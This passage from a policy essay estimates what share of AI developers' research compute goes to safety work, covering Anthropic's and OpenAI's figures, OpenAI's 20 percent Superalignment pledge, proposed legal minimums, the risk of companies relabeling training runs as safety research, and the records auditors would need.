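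In dollars, 4 percent is still a lot. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At 4 percent, safety research would have used about $30 million of compute in a week. IT之家 also relays Anthropic's point that safety research often needs less compute than frontier training, so the share is a poor measure of the whole safety effort.

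### How much of research compute goes into the run

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that took OpenAI's total spending from press reports. The $500 million excludes "derisking runs", the trial runs that prepare for a final run, but includes post-training, so pretraining alone would be somewhat less than 10 percent of the total.

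Companies rarely publish what a run cost. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu worked it out from the number of operations:

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do per second, and utilization is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice. For pretraining, the estimates use utilization of mostly 15 to 35 percent and prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The same run of 10²⁶ operations could cost $120 million at the highest utilization and lowest price, or $560 million at the lowest utilization and highest price.

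A training run of 10²⁶ operations is a useful size to consider because California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, covers models trained with more than that. At 25 percent utilization and $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $225 million. The true cost could be higher for a model that went through a lot of reinforcement learning, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining.

If two thirds of Anthropic's compute spending goes to research, a $225 million run is about 3.4 percent of what it spent on research compute in the third quarter of 2026. That spending has been growing about fourfold a year, so the same run would have been about 13.5 percent in the third quarter of 2025. If Anthropic's runs are about that size, OpenAI's 10 percent is a plausible stand-in for Anthropic's share, though a company that fits several such runs into a quarter would have a higher share.

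An outsider who overestimates the cost of the run also overestimates the ceiling for safety research, because the ceiling includes the cost of a model to study. Models have improved because of better algorithms as well as bigger runs, so it matters who pays for the experiments that found those algorithms.

### A range of 6 to 16 percent, or much wider

Combining Anthropic's 6 percent with OpenAI's 10 percent gives an illustration, although the figures come from different companies and years, and one covers a single week while the other covers a full year. Out of every 100 units of research compute, safety research uses 6 by itself, the final runs use 10, and other capability work uses 84. The lower bound for safety research is therefore 6 percent. A safety-only developer that already knew the recipe would need the same 6 units plus 10 for a final run, so the upper bound is 16 percent.

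The ceiling rises quickly if the safety-only developer has to find the recipe for itself. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the other 84 units a newcomer would need to repeat. The table gives three possibilities, along with the share that safety research would bear if it split the common costs equally with capability work:

| Other capability work that a safety-only developer would have to repeat | Floor | Equal split | Ceiling |
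|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 11% | 16% |
| Half | 6% | 32% | 58% |
| All | 6% | 53% | 100% |

Changing how a developer divides the run can move the safety share by 72 percentage points in the worked example, but by only 10 with these figures. Changing how much of the recipe counts as a shared cost can move it by another 84 points, so an auditor should probably spend more time on the experiments than on the run.

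The last row is an extreme case, because only some of the 84 units went on finding the recipe, and a safety laboratory could skip the rest. The first row is closer to the truth for a laboratory that is willing to stay a year or so behind. If the laboratory can download a good enough model, the range disappears.

The ceiling also depends on the company. With the recipe known, it would be 18.3 percent using Z.ai's share for final runs and 28.6 percent using MiniMax's. The MiniMax figure is especially uncertain because Denain and Wu could only narrow the cost of MiniMax's main video model to between $5 million and $51 million.

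These are all shares of spending. Denain and Wu note that experiments tend to keep chips less busy than final runs do, because jobs fail and researchers stop to debug them. Suppose every experiment, including the safety teams' own, runs at half the utilization of the final run. Safety research then accounts for 5.5 percent of operations and the final run for 18.2 percent, so the range becomes 5.5 to 23.6 percent. A developer could raise its upper bound by nearly 8 points by reporting operations instead of dollars.

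### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date" to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, over four years, and set up a Superalignment team for the work. Fortune reported in May 2024, soon after OpenAI disbanded the team, that it had never received that much compute and that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI later said that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company, not just by one team.

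Both accounts could be true, because OpenAI had left most of the important terms undefined. One is the quantity of compute. Suppose the chips it had secured by July 2023 could supply 100 units a year. Josh You puts the growth of OpenAI's compute spending at about threefold a year. If its compute grew at that rate, it would use 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units over the four years, or 4,000 in all. The pledge could then mean any of these:

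| Reading | Safety compute over four years | Share of all compute used |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of one year's supply, spread over four years | 20 units | 0.5% |
| 20 percent of the original chips, every year | 80 units | 2% |
| 20 percent of all compute, every year | 800 units | 20% |

The words "to date" rule out the last reading, but people who shorten the pledge to "20 percent of OpenAI's compute" probably mean it that way. Under the second reading, OpenAI could have kept its pledge in the fourth year with 0.7 percent of its compute. It is also unclear whether "secured" covers chips that a company has ordered but can't use yet.

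Which work counts is also undefined. Suppose that in the first year the Superalignment team used 5 of the 100 units, while safety training for products, misuse classifiers and pre-release tests used 10 more. OpenAI would have delivered 5 percent on Fortune's reading and 15 percent on its own. An incremental-cost test would exclude the part of the extra 10 units that is an ordinary cost of selling a model.

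The pledge also gave no rule for counting the runs that produced the models under study. If a 10-unit run had been among the 100 units, OpenAI could have reached 20 percent by adding half of it to the 15, and 25 percent by adding all of it. The published wording would have allowed this, though nothing in Fortune's report or in OpenAI's reply suggests that the company tried it.

Counting final training runs as safety research would not be enough to meet the 20 percent pledge. OpenAI's final runs made up about 7 percent of its 2024 compute spending, which includes both research and serving customers. At that ratio, a company that spent 5 percent of its compute directly on safety could count every final run in full and reach only 12 percent. To reach 20 percent, it would need to use the broader definition of safety work or measure the share against a smaller compute total.

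OpenAI could have avoided most of the argument by promising a specific number of chip-hours each year for experiments that only safety research needed. The team could then have checked the promise against its own logs. A fixed number doesn't grow with the company, so the promise would also have needed a rate of increase.

### Testing a proposed minimum

A legal minimum would raise the same questions with higher stakes. In the worked example, a developer subject to a 20 percent minimum fails if it reports safety research at its floor of 6.5 percent. It passes, without doing any more safety research, if it splits the run equally and reports 42.4 percent. Counting only 18.8 percent of the run as safety research would be enough to pass.

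The outcome is different when the run is small. The next table gives the fraction of the run that a developer would have to count as safety research to meet each minimum. The last column uses the 6 and 10 percent figures for Anthropic and OpenAI, treats the minimum as a share of research compute, and assumes that the recipe is known:

| Minimum safety share | Worked example | Combined real figures |
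|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 4.9% of the run | 40% of the run |
| 20 percent | 18.8% of the run | Impossible |
| One third | 37.3% of the run | Impossible |

Minimums of 20 percent and one third are above the 16 percent ceiling in the last column, so the developer would fail under every valid way of dividing the run, and regulators wouldn't have to choose one. A company in that position would have a strong reason to argue that its recipe-finding experiments were also a shared cost. A law with a high minimum needs a rule for those experiments even if it excludes the run.

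Meeting a minimum honestly takes much more compute. If the developer in the worked example could count only the 90 units that safety research adds, and left everything else unchanged, it would have to raise those 90 units to 325 to reach 20 percent, or to 650 to reach one third. If it couldn't get more chips, it would have to move 188 units from capability work to safety research to reach 20 percent of the same 1,390-unit total.

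The one-third proposal by Bengio and co-authors applies to research budgets, which pay for staff as well as compute, and it covers both safety and ethical use. Suppose a developer spends $75 million of a $100 million budget on compute and $25 million on staff. If safety research gets 6 percent of the compute and a quarter of the staff, it has $10.75 million, or 10.75 percent of the budget. Also counting all of a shared run that takes 10 percent of the compute would raise this to 18.25 percent. Both figures are well short of a third, but they are higher than the shares of compute alone, which would be 6 and 16 percent.

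The AI Futures Project's minimum is for *transparent* safety research. On a plain reading, that should exclude most of a frontier run, since companies keep their recipes and training data secret. According to Gan, the group also proposes a minimum share of compute for customers. Both customers and safety researchers use the finished model, so a law with both minimums would have to forbid a developer from counting the same run toward both.

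Gan's model helps to show what a developer can't achieve by relabeling its compute. The model has a regulator that limits how much service customers may lose. Services rise with the square root of customers' compute, so cutting customers from their original 45 percent to a share *i* costs them

1 − √(i / 0.45)

of their services while the developer is still advancing the frontier. If the regulator allows a loss of 11.5 percent, customers can fall to about 35.2 percent of compute. With capability research still at 50 percent, safety research can then rise from 5 percent to about 14.8 percent.

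In the same model, half of safety learning comes without dedicated compute, for example from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. The speed of learning, relative to the speed at a 5 percent share, is therefore

½ + ½√(s / 0.05).

Raising the safety share *s* to 14.8 percent makes safety researchers learn about 36 percent faster. A developer could report the same 14.8 percent by relabeling a fifth of its capability compute as safety research, on the grounds that safety researchers use the resulting model. Its safety researchers would learn no faster than before, and customers would give up nothing. The reductions in catastrophe risk that Gan calculates would not happen either, because they come from the additional research.

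Relabeling could even change the policy that follows from the model. When capability research has more than about 64 percent of compute, Gan finds that regulators should take the next unit of safety compute from capability research, even if customers could use every chip that a finished frontier frees. Below that share, under the same assumption, they should take it from customers. A developer with 70 percent of its compute in capability research could label 10 points of pretraining as safety research and report 60 percent. A regulator who trusted the label would then take the compute from customers instead of capability research.

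The assumptions behind these numbers are debatable. Gan took the risk estimates from an AI Futures Project scenario and chose the square roots partly for convenience. But the objection to relabeling doesn't depend on these assumptions, because in any model where safety knowledge comes from research, counting a larger share of the same run as safety research doesn't add to that knowledge.

### The records an auditor would need

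Anthropic has called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", in a passage that Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes. That is true of the chip-hours a company has already used. The bounds also depend on what it would have done otherwise, and for that an auditor needs documents as well as logs:

| Record | What the auditor would learn | Bound |
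|---|---|---|
| Log of every job, from the first trial runs to the last safety experiment | Direct compute for each category | Both |
| Chip contracts, bills and utilization figures | Whether the log is complete, and how to convert between hours, operations and dollars | Both |
| Plans and revenue forecasts from before the run, including rejected options | Whether capability work alone would have justified the same run | Floor |
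| Changes to the run that safety staff requested | How much those changes added | Floor |
| Requests and approvals for dual-purpose experiments | Whether a product team would have run them anyway | Floor |
| Safety projects that needed the developer's own model, with reasons | What size of model a safety-only developer would have needed | Ceiling |
| Open-weight models and offers of access available before the run | The cheapest substitute | Ceiling |
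| Recipe-finding experiments, and what was public when they began | How much a safety-only developer would have had to repeat | Ceiling |

The log that Dean and Larsen propose would supply much of the first row. Its sample entries include a research job of 96,000 chip-hours, listed with the names of its training script and data, and another of 12,400 chip-hours, listed with files for evaluations and reinforcement learning. Both are labeled "R&D". The smaller job could be a safety test or an attempt to make the model better at programming, and an auditor would have to ask the team or read its proposal to find out. Westover and Sheffield's strict sorting rules would classify the job quickly, but the floor depends on why the team ran the job.

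Dean and Larsen argue that with extra auditing measures, regulators could keep the error in such accounts to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat. That is accurate enough for their purpose, because in one of their examples a slowdown cuts capability research from 66 to 20 percent of compute, and a 6-point error could not hide that change. But if they mean 6 percent of all compute, the error would be larger than Anthropic's whole safety share, which is about 4 percent of the total. An auditor would therefore need to check the safety teams' jobs individually, which should be manageable because there are fewer of them.

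Some outsiders may soon be able to ask for the other documents. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several organizations monitor its compute figures, with access similar to that of its internal risk teams. Before a run starts, these evaluators could read the plan for it and ask the safety teams which free models they had considered and why those weren't good enough. A company has little reason to write such a list for itself, and after the run its teams could easily remember every substitute as inadequate.
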